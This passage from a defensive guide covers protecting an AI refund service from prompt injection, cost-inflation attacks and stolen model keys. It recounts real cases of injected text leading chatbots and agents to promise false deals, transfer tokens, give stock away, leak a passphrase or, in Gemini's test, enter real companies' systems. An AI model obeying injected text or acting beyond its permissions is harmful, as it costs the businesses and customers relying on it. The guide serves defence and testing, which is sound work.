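Filters are a poor defence against decoys because a puzzle isn't forbidden content. Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrails, and none flagged the attack. They also had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text from the documents. This eliminated the extra reasoning when the attacker had written the decoy to fit its document, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, probably because the filter removed useful information too. Paraphrasing the documents reduced the increase in reasoning to 1.5 times, with accuracy at 40%. Attackers may not need puzzles, since *CODE* (2026) proposes poisoned documents that prolong a model's reasoning through contradictions.

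A cap on reasoning tokens works whatever the document contains. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting it from the user's question, which is more trustworthy than the retrieved text. The refund service can use a fixed cap because its task hardly varies. If normal decisions take fewer than 1,000 tokens, the retailer could stop the model at 2,000 and refer the case to an employee. A seller's decoy would send every complaint about his kettle to staff, which would waste their time but also draw attention to his product description.

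Researchers have paid little attention to such defences. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, five dealt with availability and cost, and none of the 50 defences targeted either. They ran extra searches on this subject, so the research gap is probably real. Companies do already have quotas, timeouts and output caps, which ordinary software enforces, but they have less evidence on how tight a cap can be before the model's decisions suffer.

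### Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes

Limits also have to take effect quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a May 2026 case of LLMjacking in which an intruder used a compromised cloud identity with a long-term access key. The intruder's first calls to the cloud's language models failed, and an error message showed that the account's owner had not completed a required form. The intruder then created temporary credentials with administrator rights, named the session to resemble an ordinary login, and probably used it to submit the form.

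The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the service throttled them. Most appeared to come from customers using the stolen access, since the requests varied widely in length and the models they called. Many produced validation errors, so the victim probably didn't pay for 200,000 answers. Shivam (2026) notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gives no final bill.

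The throttling worked, but a token bucket with 1,000 permits would have been empty within the first second. A company that rents models can often set such limits itself. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to raise them, so any change to a limit should trigger an alert.

Spending limits are a slower backstop. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 on its lowest standard tier and $200,000 on its highest. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote, a thief running Claude Fable 5 at the maximum output rate would reach the cap in 100 minutes on the lowest tier, which allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, and in about three and a half days on the highest, which allows 800,000. A company on a high tier should therefore set its own lower limit.

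A spending cap can also help an attacker who wants to shut the service down. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, the API stops processing its requests until the first of the next month unless the customer gets the cap raised. If the retailer rented its model, it could give the refund service and the product-search assistant separate budgets, so that a flood of searches couldn't stop refunds. An alert at twice a normal day's spending would give staff time to react. A company that runs its own model doesn't pay per token, but Kubernetes may add rented machines as traffic grows, so the number of model copies needs a limit.

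### Signs of a scripted campaign

A single message from a campaign may look harmless. Microsoft notes that in attacks meant to run up costs, the prompts contain nothing suspicious, but the application's usage differs sharply from its past usage. Most of the useful signals come from comparing messages and accounts over time.

| Signal | How software can find it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
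| Near-duplicate messages | Compare the short word sequences they share | A faulty batch of kettles |
| Several refusals, then an approval | Search the history of each order | The customer added a photograph |
| Unusual tool calls | Compare them with the calls the task needs | The model made a mistake |
| Many accounts with one pattern | Group accounts by card, address, product and timing | A family or an office |
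| Unusually long reasoning | Compare token counts with the normal range | A complicated complaint |

Software can find near-duplicates by splitting each message into overlapping three-word sequences and measuring how many sequences two messages share. If two messages have 50 different sequences each and share 40, there are 60 different sequences between them, so the overlap is 40/60, or 67%. The retailer might flag pairs above 50%. Microsoft offers alerts for large numbers of identical requests to one AI service and for abnormal volumes, but a script that rewords its messages avoids the identical-request alert. An attacker who cycles through AutoPI's 132 ways of constructing an injection may also avoid the overlap test. But her messages still have to concern an order, and the refund still has to reach a card she can use, so grouping requests by order and card can find attacks that comparing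 their wording misses.

A run of refusals followed by an approval is most suspicious when the evidence hasn't changed. The software can check whether the customer added a photograph or the courier updated the delivery note between the last refusal and the approval. If only the wording of the complaint changed, an employee should review the case.

Tool calls are probably the best early signal. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed calls may expose an attack before it succeeds. The refund model outputs only a decision and a reason from a fixed list. Honest complaints should rarely make it request another customer's order or a tool that doesn't exist, so three such requests from one account in a week justify an investigation.

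Links between accounts can reveal a campaign even if each account stays within its limits. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In the CrowdStrike case, the intruder also sent requests of one or a few tokens, mostly to one large model in a single region, apparently to check that the service still worked. A company can set alerts for tiny requests that recur at regular intervals and for requests to models or regions it doesn't normally use.

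Combining signals reduces false alarms. If two independent signals each occur in 1% of honest requests, both occur in 0.01%. With 100,000 requests a day, that is 10 false alarms instead of 1,000. The actual number will be higher because signals are often related. For example, a faulty batch of kettles will produce both similar messages and repeated complaints.

### What to log, and how to protect it

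David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. For each refund request, the log should contain:

- the time, account, order, network address and payment card
- the full context, with the source of each part, and the model's complete output
- every tool call and its arguments, including calls that the software blocked
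- the filter's score, the decision and the amount
- the number of input, output and reasoning tokens
- the versions of the model, system prompt and policy

Such a log contains a lot of private information. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which users often disclosed sensitive details to chatbots, and in which language models inferred people's location and income from ordinary text. Removing names therefore doesn't make the messages anonymous.

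The retailer can keep two logs. One holds times, token counts, decisions and tool names, and most security staff can search it. The other holds the encrypted text. Only a few people can open it, and the system records each time they do. Software should remove passwords and card numbers before writing either log. To recognise a card that several accounts share, it can replace the number with a keyed hash, a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same card always produces the same code. An ordinary hash is too weak because an attacker can calculate the codes for all plausible card numbers and look for a match.

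The retailer also has to decide when to delete the text. An account making 20 attempts a day may take 35 days to succeed, so a 30-day log would have lost the start of the campaign. Ninety days seems a reasonable compromise, with longer storage only for cases under investigation. As it runs, the service should send copies to a separate system, where an intruder in the container can't alter them.

The logs also contain the attackers' injections. If an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise suspicious complaints, the assistant may follow the instructions injected into them, so it should have no tools that can change or send anything.

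### Replies that reveal less

Detailed error messages can help attackers as well as honest programmers. When a caller exceeds a rate limit, Anthropic's API identifies the limit and often gives the number of seconds to wait. Its responses also include the number of requests remaining. An attacker can use this information to run a script just below every limit. In the CrowdStrike case, an error message showed the intruder which form to submit.

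The retailer should therefore show customers the same error message when they reach a rate limit as when a filter flags their request or the system blocks a tool call. The message can say that an employee will look at the request.

The replies should also take about the same time. If a filter rejects a message in a tenth of a second and the model takes four seconds, the delay shows whether the message reached the model. The retailer could send all decisions by email an hour after the complaint. This would also slow an attacker who revises each text based on the last result, since 13 rounds of revision would take 13 hours. Extra accounts would let her try more texts at once, but she would still have to wait for an answer before each revision.

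### The first hour

If an employee finds that a customer has used an injected message to obtain three refunds, the first steps are to stop further payments and preserve the evidence.

1. **Suspend the tool.** An engineer turns off the refund tool in the payment code, where the model can't override the change. The service keeps accepting complaints but refers them all to employees.
2. **Revoke the keys.** The engineer cancels the credentials that the refund application uses, along with any others that appeared in the model's context, and ends active sessions. Disabling a stolen key may not be enough. The function names in CrowdStrike's case match those of Amazon's cloud, where temporary credentials can keep working after their owner disables the original key. The engineer also has to remove the permissions of the identity that created them.
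3. **Preserve the logs.** Somebody stops automatic deletion and copies the logs, the current system prompt and the affected product descriptions to separate storage. This has to happen before anyone restarts the containers to install new keys, because a restart can erase files stored inside them.
4. **Block the pattern.** The gateway refers messages that resemble the successful one, and any from linked accounts or cards, to an employee. If the instructions came from a product description, the retailer removes it from the context of every request. Since the attacker can reword her text, this step only buys time.
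5. **Search for earlier successes.** The refunds that staff noticed may not have been the first. They should search past approvals for similar text, the same cards and the same unusual tool calls, and list every suspect payment so that the company can decide which to reverse.

When an attacker has stolen a model key, there may be no tool to suspend, so the first step is to revoke access. Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*, a guide to floods of requests against a rented model, also advises contacting the cloud provider and having the security team check whether the incident is part of a larger campaign.

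The employee on duty needs permission to suspend the refund tool without a manager's approval. A false alarm delays some refunds by an hour, but an attacker with a working injection text and 50 accounts could collect 2,450 euros in a few minutes by getting one 49-euro order refunded on each account.

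## Deciding which business decisions the output may settle

An attacker can collect fifty refunds in a few minutes only because the model's output triggers each payment directly. If an employee had to confirm each refund, the same injected text would produce fifty wrong recommendations and perhaps no loss. The company therefore has to decide what a later program or person may do with each kind of output.

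| Output | What happens next | Harm if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text answer | A customer relies on it | The company may have to keep a promise it never meant to make |
| Score or verdict | Software ranks or rejects people by it | A weak applicant displaces a better one |
| Structured field | A program pays, books or changes a price | Money leaves before anyone looks |
| Summary | An employee or customer acts on it | The person approves something the evidence doesn't support |

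### Answers that customers treat as promises

In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found they could bargain with its ChatGPT-based assistant. The Decoder reports that Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager and told the chatbot what deal to offer. He got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a luxury resort weekend included. Chris Bakke instructed the chatbot to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. Both were direct prompt injections, but the dealer doesn't seem to have handed over a car under either deal. According to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*, the Tahoe sold for over $76,000, and the dealer didn't honour the deal and shut the chatbot down.

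In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's error, although nobody had manipulated the chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

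Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The two fares he lists add up to C$1,640.36, but he used a total of C$1,630.36, so the damages look ten dollars too low.)

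Moffatt had to show that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Bakke could hardly have shown that, since he had dictated the chatbot's words himself. An indirect injection could be harder for a company to defend. If a seller's product description makes the retailer's chatbot promise a two-year refund period, a customer who believes the promise has done nothing wrong and is much closer to Moffatt's position than to Bakke's. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, but a company would be unwise to count on those courts accepting Air Canada's argument.

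The retailer can avoid both problems by not letting the model write policy. The model picks the passage of the published refund terms that answers the question, and ordinary code displays that passage word for word.

### Hidden instructions in papers, CVs and advertisements

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had used white text or tiny print to hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Crouse (2025), in *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*, reports 17 such papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such papers, with instructions ranging from a simple demand for praise to a detailed evaluation scheme.

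Some defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The study rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the machine-learning conference ICML also called such prompts misconduct and compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one.

These were real attempts at indirect injection, but there is little evidence that they worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one such prompt on a language model. The model's review included negative points despite the request to leave them out. It also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the test couldn't show that the request for praise had any effect.

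Hidden text has worked on reviewers' AI tools for another purpose, though. The organisers of ICML 2026 put their own hidden prompts into every submitted paper to catch referees who used AI without permission, and The Transmitter (2026) reports that they identified hundreds. The referees' tools presumably followed the hidden text and left a recognisable trace in the reviews. It is probably easier to make a model add a harmless phrase than give dishonest praise. Hundreds of successes against whatever tools the referees used suggest that the authors' prompts failed because of what the authors requested.

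Attempts to influence business decisions are harder to assess. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes web pages with text meant to make recruitment software label a candidate "extremely qualified", but it doesn't establish that any employer's software did so. In December 2025, Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" on a page with hidden instructions telling an AI ad checker to approve it. One page contained 24 separate injection attempts. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against an ad checker in use.

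Rankings are a tempting target because a small change in a score can change the outcome. If an employer interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants out of 500, moving somebody from 21st place to 20th changes the outcome for two people, and neither score looks odd. The employer can make this harder by having the model extract facts, such as years of experience or a licence number, and using ordinary code to compare them with the job's requirements. An applicant can still lie about a licence, but the employer can check it with the issuer.

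### Outputs that change a price or move money

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a demonstration with fake customers, in which the security company used Microsoft's no-code agent builder to make an AI travel agent that could update bookings. The developers meant customers to change only their dates or number of guests, but the same permission covered the price field, and an injected request changed a price from $1,000 to $0. A booking system that used its own price list instead of the agent's figure would have charged the full amount.

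An injection on 4 May 2026 moved real money. The cryptocurrency service Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, and anyone who could post from Grok's account on the social network X could control it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* summarises press reports of the attack:

1. The attacker sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes as unlocking the ability to make transfers.
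2. He asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankrbot, Bankr's trading bot.
3. The decoded message was an instruction to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens to a particular wallet, and Bankrbot carried it out.

The database lists the tokens' value as about $200,000, while BeInCrypto puts it at about $150,000. Bankr reported that roughly 80% of the funds were returned and the rest was in dispute. Grok did little more than translate a message. The loss occurred because Bankrbot wrongly treated text dictated by a stranger as an order from the wallet's owner. A limit on transfers to unfamiliar wallets would have reduced the loss even if Grok had repeated every word.

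A limit on one action does not restrict others, as a staged test at the Wall Street Journal showed. Anthropic let reporters try to mislead Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase without asking. The reporters persuaded it to cut every price to zero, which the spending limit did not prevent. To Vima, which carries the Journal's account, reports that Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had agreed to buy for "marketing purposes". The business finished more than $1,000 in the red.

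This was mostly ordinary persuasion, and it had worked before. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded an earlier version into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A retailer that caps refunds should therefore also list everything else the service can give away, such as discount codes, replacement kettles and free delivery.

### Messages that mislead a person

Some injections work only if a person acts on the assistant's output. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an authorised test at a bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers transferred two cents with instructions in the description field. When the recipient later asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and its answer could become a convincing phishing message inside the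 bank's own app.

Attackers can also get a company's own chatbot to send phishing emails. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested customer-service chatbots over a few weekends and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Some of the chatbots offered to email the user a transcript of the chat. He forged the sender of a message and added a simple instruction, which made them email someone else from the company's real support address. He tested live services, and Heaton doesn't describe any harm to customers.

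In the refund service, the employee who approves large refunds is at risk of being misled. Suppose she sees only the model's summary, "Courier confirms the lid was cracked", but the courier's note records an intact kettle. If she approves the refund, the attacker's instruction has passed a human check without anyone examining the evidence.

### One text, 2,000 refunds

Human employees make different mistakes, which limits how much fraudsters can gain from a single trick. Suppose a false story would persuade an employee 2% of the time, and fraudsters try it on 2,000 orders of 200 euros each. About 40 refunds would go through. If the employees judge independently, the loss will nearly always be between 4,000 and 12,000 euros.

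If one model handles all 2,000 orders and an injected text has a 2% chance of working on it, the average loss is again 8,000 euros, but the text will probably work on almost every order or on almost none. The retailer has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing 400,000 euros. The attacker can also test her text on one low-priced order and use it widely only if it works, so the 2% offers less protection than it seems to.

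Running more copies of the service doesn't help, because each copy loads the same model and system prompt. Limits on accounts and payment cards don't help much either if the attacker publishes the injection text and 2,000 strangers each use it on their own order. Many people visited the Watsonville dealer's chatbot after Bakke's post went viral.

A second model that checks the first may share its weaknesses. In a later stage of the newsroom test, Anthropic added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The reporters staged a boardroom coup with fabricated PDFs, and both agents accepted them as genuine. A model from another developer might resist an injection that works on the first, but it has no better way of knowing that a document is forged unless software checks the document against a trusted source.

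A cap on total payments works however many copies or customers the attacker uses. If the payment code stops automatic refunds at 5,000 euros a day, only 25 refunds of 200 euros can go through each day, and refunding the 2,000 orders would take 80 days.

| Attack discovered after | Loss with the cap | Loss without it, if all 2,000 claims arrive on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,000 euros | 400,000 euros |
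| 7 days | 35,000 euros | 400,000 euros |
| 30 days | 150,000 euros | 400,000 euros |
| 80 days | 400,000 euros | 400,000 euros |

The cap limits the loss on any one day, but the total loss depends on how quickly the attack is detected. Reaching the cap on an ordinary day should therefore trigger an alert.

All copies of the payment code have to share one limit, because ten copies that each allow 5,000 euros would together allow 50,000. The code also has to reserve the money before it pays, or two simultaneous requests could both use the last 200 euros. Like the limits on messages, the payment limit should cover the previous 24 hours rather than reset at midnight.

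Refunds beyond the cap should go to employees, so that an attacker can't block honest customers by using it up.

### Leaving the model a smaller question

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Employers expect some customers to deceive their staff, so ordinary software limits how much each customer can receive. OpenAI recommends asking which controls would apply to a human in the same job and applying them to the agent.

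This is good advice, but the comparison has to account for scale. An employee who settles 50 cases a day with a limit of 200 euros per refund could lose the company at most 10,000 euros a day. A model with the same limit could settle thousands of cases, so it should have the controls of a whole department, which has a budget and an auditor as well as a limit on each refund.

Brown (2025), in *Securing the Frontier*, adds that any program receiving a model's output should trust it no more than text from a user. For a customer who claims that a 180-euro coffee machine arrived damaged, the code could apply these checks in order:

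1. **Format.** The code accepts one of the three decisions and a reason from the fixed list, and sends anything else to an employee.
2. **Eligibility.** The code confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that the courier delivered it within the last 30 days and that no full refund has gone out. If one of these tests fails, the model's approval has no effect.
3. **Amount.** The code takes the 180 euros from the order record and subtracts an earlier partial refund of 30 euros. The most it can pay is 150 euros.
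4. **Caps.** The code reserves the amount from the limits for this customer and for the day.
5. **Delay.** The payment waits 24 hours. If software finds the same unusual wording in a dozen other claims by then, it holds them all.
6. **Approval.** An employee decides if the amount is above 100 euros or if the courier's record doesn't support the claim.

After these checks, the model's output settles only whether the complaint describes damage to an eligible product. The delay makes a scripted attack easier to detect, because forty similar approvals are easier to notice together in a queue than one at a time.

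How many decisions employees should review depends partly on cost. If a review takes six minutes and an employee costs 30 euros an hour, each review costs three euros. Reviewing 20-euro refunds therefore saves money only if it stops a wrong payment in more than 15% of cases. For 200-euro refunds, the threshold is 1.5%. This supports paying small refunds automatically within a daily cap, as long as somebody monitors how often the service reaches the cap.

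The retailer might divide its decisions like this:

| Decision | Who settles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where a parcel is | Software, from the courier's data | The model only has to recognise the question |
| A small refund that the courier's record supports | The model, within the caps | A trusted record confirms the claim and the loss is small |
| A large refund, or one without supporting evidence | An employee | One error is expensive or hard to detect |
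| A final refusal | An employee, if the customer objects | The customer bears the cost of a mistake |
| Closing an account or rejecting a job applicant | An employee | The harm to the person may be hard to undo |

Refusals are easy to overlook because they cost the retailer nothing at first. A seller who wants to avoid returns could plant text that makes the model reject valid complaints about his kettles. This would not trigger a payment cap, so the retailer should also compare refusal rates between sellers.

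### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Brown recommends human approval for critical or irreversible actions. How much protection this gives depends on how often the person rejects the machine's output when it is wrong. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

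People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Neither experiment involved refunds, and an order record is easier to read than a mammogram. But an employee who approves refunds faces both difficulties, because she sees the model's suggestion and it is usually right. She may also be tempted to have another model do the checking. Referees for ICML 2026 were supposed to provide human review of research papers, but hundreds of them used AI against the rules. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of its submissions, over these violations.

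To reduce the model's influence on the employee, the approval screen should show the complaint, the photograph and the courier's note directly from their sources, with hidden characters made visible, and ask for the employee's decision before revealing the model's. Each approver also needs a realistic workload. Reviewing 200 cases at two minutes each takes six hours and forty minutes, which leaves little time in a working day for difficult cases.

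The retailer can measure how well employees catch errors by occasionally inserting cases with known errors. If an employee approves 30 of 100 planted frauds, the retailer knows roughly what share of fraud she misses and can lower the caps or change the screen. The payment code must recognise planted cases so that it never pays them.

Even imperfect reviewers can detect a repeated attack from a small sample. Suppose employees check a random 2% of automatic refunds and recognise half of the fraudulent ones they see. Each fraudulent refund then has a 1% chance of discovery. If an attacker gets 25 refunds a day, staff have a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of catching at least one on the first day and an 83% chance within a week. An attacker who takes a single refund will probably escape, but she costs the retailer at most 200 euros.

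### Finding and reversing the affected decisions

When staff discover a working injection, they need to know which past decisions it changed. The request log contains the context and the model's output, which helps to find the text. Reversing its effects also requires a record of what each decision led to:

- a decision number that also appears on the payment, the email to the customer and any change to the account
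- the evidence as it stood at the time, since a seller may since have edited his product description
- the version of the eligibility rules and the result of each check
- the name of the employee who approved the case, what the screen showed her and whether she overruled the model
- any later system that used the result, such as a fraud score or a seller's rating

The company can search these records for the injected text and close variants, then decide each affected case again with that text removed. An employee or a corrected set of rules should make the new decision, because the same model may repeat its mistake. Rechecking a random sample of apparently unaffected cases can reveal variants the search missed.

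A decision affected by an injection may still be correct. If a planted product description causes the service to approve every complaint about a kettle, some of those customers will still have received broken kettles. The retailer should recover money only from people who weren't entitled to it, and may prefer to claim the rest from the seller.

Some effects are much easier to reverse than others. The retailer can use one command to cancel a refund that is still in its 24-hour delay. After the money has reached a customer's card, recovering it may require her cooperation or a legal claim. The company can't withdraw a phishing email that a customer has already read, so it has to warn the recipients. In the Grok case, the recipient sold the tokens soon after the transfer.

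Rankings take more work to correct because each position depends on the others. An employer who finds an injected CV has to rank the whole group again, since that CV may have displaced an applicant who would otherwise have been interviewed. If the job has already been filled, the employer may have no adequate remedy, so there is a strong reason to check CVs for hidden text before ranking them.

### European rules and when they apply

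The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers of these systems to ensure that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too heavily. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter a system's output by exploiting its weaknesses. Prompt injection fits that description, though the term doesn't appear in the article.

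The European Union postponed these rules in July 2026. The table also lists two duties that already apply, including one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| Rule | Systems or decisions covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
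| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots and other systems with transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | 25 May 2018 |

The National Law Review notes that Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The annex doesn't list refunds for household goods, so Articles 14 and 15 probably won't cover the refund service. They would cover a tool the retailer used to rank job applicants. The retailer would also need to keep that tool's logs for at least six months, longer than the 90 days that might suit a refund log.

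If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the new rules apply, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer's hiring tool from 2026 could therefore remain outside Articles 14 and 15 for years, although the same injected CV would work on it.

The law firm Cobalt points out that the postponement didn't affect Article 50. The retailer already has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

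The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR either. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act generally leaves the GDPR untouched. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the version in force.

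Refusing a 49-euro refund is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but the GDPR's examples of such effects include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Adding an employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer whose staff accept nearly every ranking without opening the CVs could face the same argument. Its best evidence that a person made the decision would be records of how often staff overruled the model and what they looked at before deciding.

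## Testing the whole service with an automated attacker

The refund service now has fixed payment arguments, request limits, a filter and a daily cap. Each may work alone and still leave a gap where two of them meet. The payment code might cap refunds, for example, while a newer tool that sends replacement kettles has no limit. The retailer can look for such gaps by running an attack program against a copy of the complete service:

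1. Get written permission for the test.
2. Build an isolated copy with invented data and disabled payments.
3. List the outcomes that must never happen, and write a software check for each.
4. Choose the attackers and fix the number of attempts.
5. Run the test without changing anything partway through.
6. Repair what broke, then test again with some new scenarios.

### Permission and an isolated copy

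The permission should name the systems, the dates, the addresses the attacks will come from and a person who can stop the test. Other companies may have to give permission too. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to compare attacks fairly, notes that repeated hostile queries can lead a commercial model provider to restrict or suspend an account. A retailer that rents its model should therefore ask the provider first and test from a separate account, so that a suspension can't stop real refunds.

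The copy should run the same images, model file, system prompt and payment code as the real service. The retailer can confirm this by comparing digests. The customers, orders and courier's notes are invented. Payments go to the payment provider's test mode, or to a small program that records each call and moves no money. The copy holds no production keys and can't connect to the internet.

In a May 2026 test that lacked that last precaution, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. The security evaluator Irregular had asked it to collect information from software that belonged to a fictional organisation. Küstür (2026) reports in *Gemini test sırasında üç gerçek şirketin sistemine girdi* that the test environment had internet access by mistake, and that the fictional organisation shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials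 from public code repositories in the other two. It stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real, but an attack program may not do the same. Before starting, the retailer should check from inside the copy that the block on outside connections works. Invented web addresses should end in ".test", which nobody can register.

### Writing down what must never happen

Google's AI red team starts an exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, according to Google Cloud. The refund service has at least two kinds of attacker. A customer can send messages and read the replies, while a marketplace seller can edit a product description but can't see the replies. The forbidden outcomes follow from what each attacker might gain.

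| Forbidden outcome | Where software looks for it |
|---|---|
| A refund on another customer's order | Test payments, compared with the order's owner |
| Refunds above the price paid or the daily cap | The sum of the test payments |
| An approval that contradicts the courier's note | The decision, compared with the invented note |
| Another customer's details in a reply, email or notes field | A search for names that occur in only one invented record |
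| A connection to an address that isn't permitted | The outbound proxy's log |
| A refusal that contradicts the evidence | The decision, compared with the invented evidence |

The model's reply can look normal during a successful attack, so these checks examine what changed in the system. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared office workspaces. In one task, a planted note made the model GLM 5.3 Flash write a project's passphrase into a shared folder while still finishing its assigned work. Anyone who judged the run by the finished work would have missed the leak. The benchmark counts the unauthorised write as the failure and doesn't penalise an agent for only reading the note.

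The checks should also be independent of the defences. In the April 2026 evaluation of chatbot defences, the output filter and the scoring program looked for the same text, so both would have missed a password spelled backwards. The retailer should count refunds in the test payment provider's records, not in the refund application's own log. An employee should also read a sample of replies to look for leaks that a text search can't find.

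It helps to record separately the cases in which the model made a forbidden decision and the code rejected it. If the payment code blocked all forty of the model's improper approvals, the service passed, but only because of that one check.

A clean result could also mean that the test doesn't work. To rule this out, an engineer can switch off the eligibility rules in the copy, plant an easy attack, and confirm that an improper refund goes through and that the software reports it.

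### Scanners, adaptive attackers and people

| Tester | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Showing whether an update reopened an old hole | Every attack that isn't in the set |
| Open-source scanner | Quick coverage of known kinds of attack | Breaches of business rules that nobody has described to it |
| Adaptive attacker | Persistent rewording against this particular service | Techniques and input channels outside its search |
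| Human testers | Unexpected combinations of features | Anything they run out of time for |

Public collections of injections are large enough to fill a regression set. *IPI-proxy* (2026) lists several, including InjecAgent, with 1,054 test cases, and LLMail-Inject, with 208,095 different submissions from 839 people who attacked an email assistant. But researchers built these collections to evaluate models in simulated settings, and the hostile web pages in them work only if the agent can reach the attacker's address. *IPI-proxy* reuses the texts in an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between a browsing agent and the web. For the refund service, a script can write the same texts into invented complaints, product descriptions and courier's notes. The most valuable entries will be the retailer's own, which should include every injection that has ever worked on the service.

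Webster's *How to Red Team Gemini* describes how to use the scanner Promptfoo on Google's models, though he co-founded the company behind it and so isn't a neutral judge. A scanner can quickly test whether the service recites its system prompt, but it can't flag a refund for an intact kettle as a breach until somebody writes that rule.

An adaptive attacker such as AutoPI needs a small adapter that lists the scenarios, places each text, runs the service once and reports whether the attack worked. AutoPI attacks only through text and doesn't choose where to put it, so the retailer has to supply scenarios for each place an attacker can write. The model that writes the attacks should probably run on the retailer's own machines, because a commercial provider may refuse the work. When Damianakis and Psounis used a commercial model just to label injections, its safety filter stopped 384 of 7,455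 calls. An attempt that ends in such a refusal or a crash doesn't measure the service's resistance, so the results should list it separately.

People are slow at finding injections, which is one reason Google DeepMind (2025) gives for automating its own search. But people can succeed where an automated search fails, as they did in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. The retailer should have people test what the automated attacker handles worst, such as photographs, disputes that run over several messages, and customers who combine a refund with a discount code.

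A team could reasonably run the regression set at every deployment and the adaptive attacker whenever the model, system prompt or tools change. Human testers could test the service before launch and perhaps once a year after that.

### Fixing the number of attempts

The retailer should choose the attempt budget before the test starts, because a team that can stop whenever it likes will be tempted to stop while the result still looks good.

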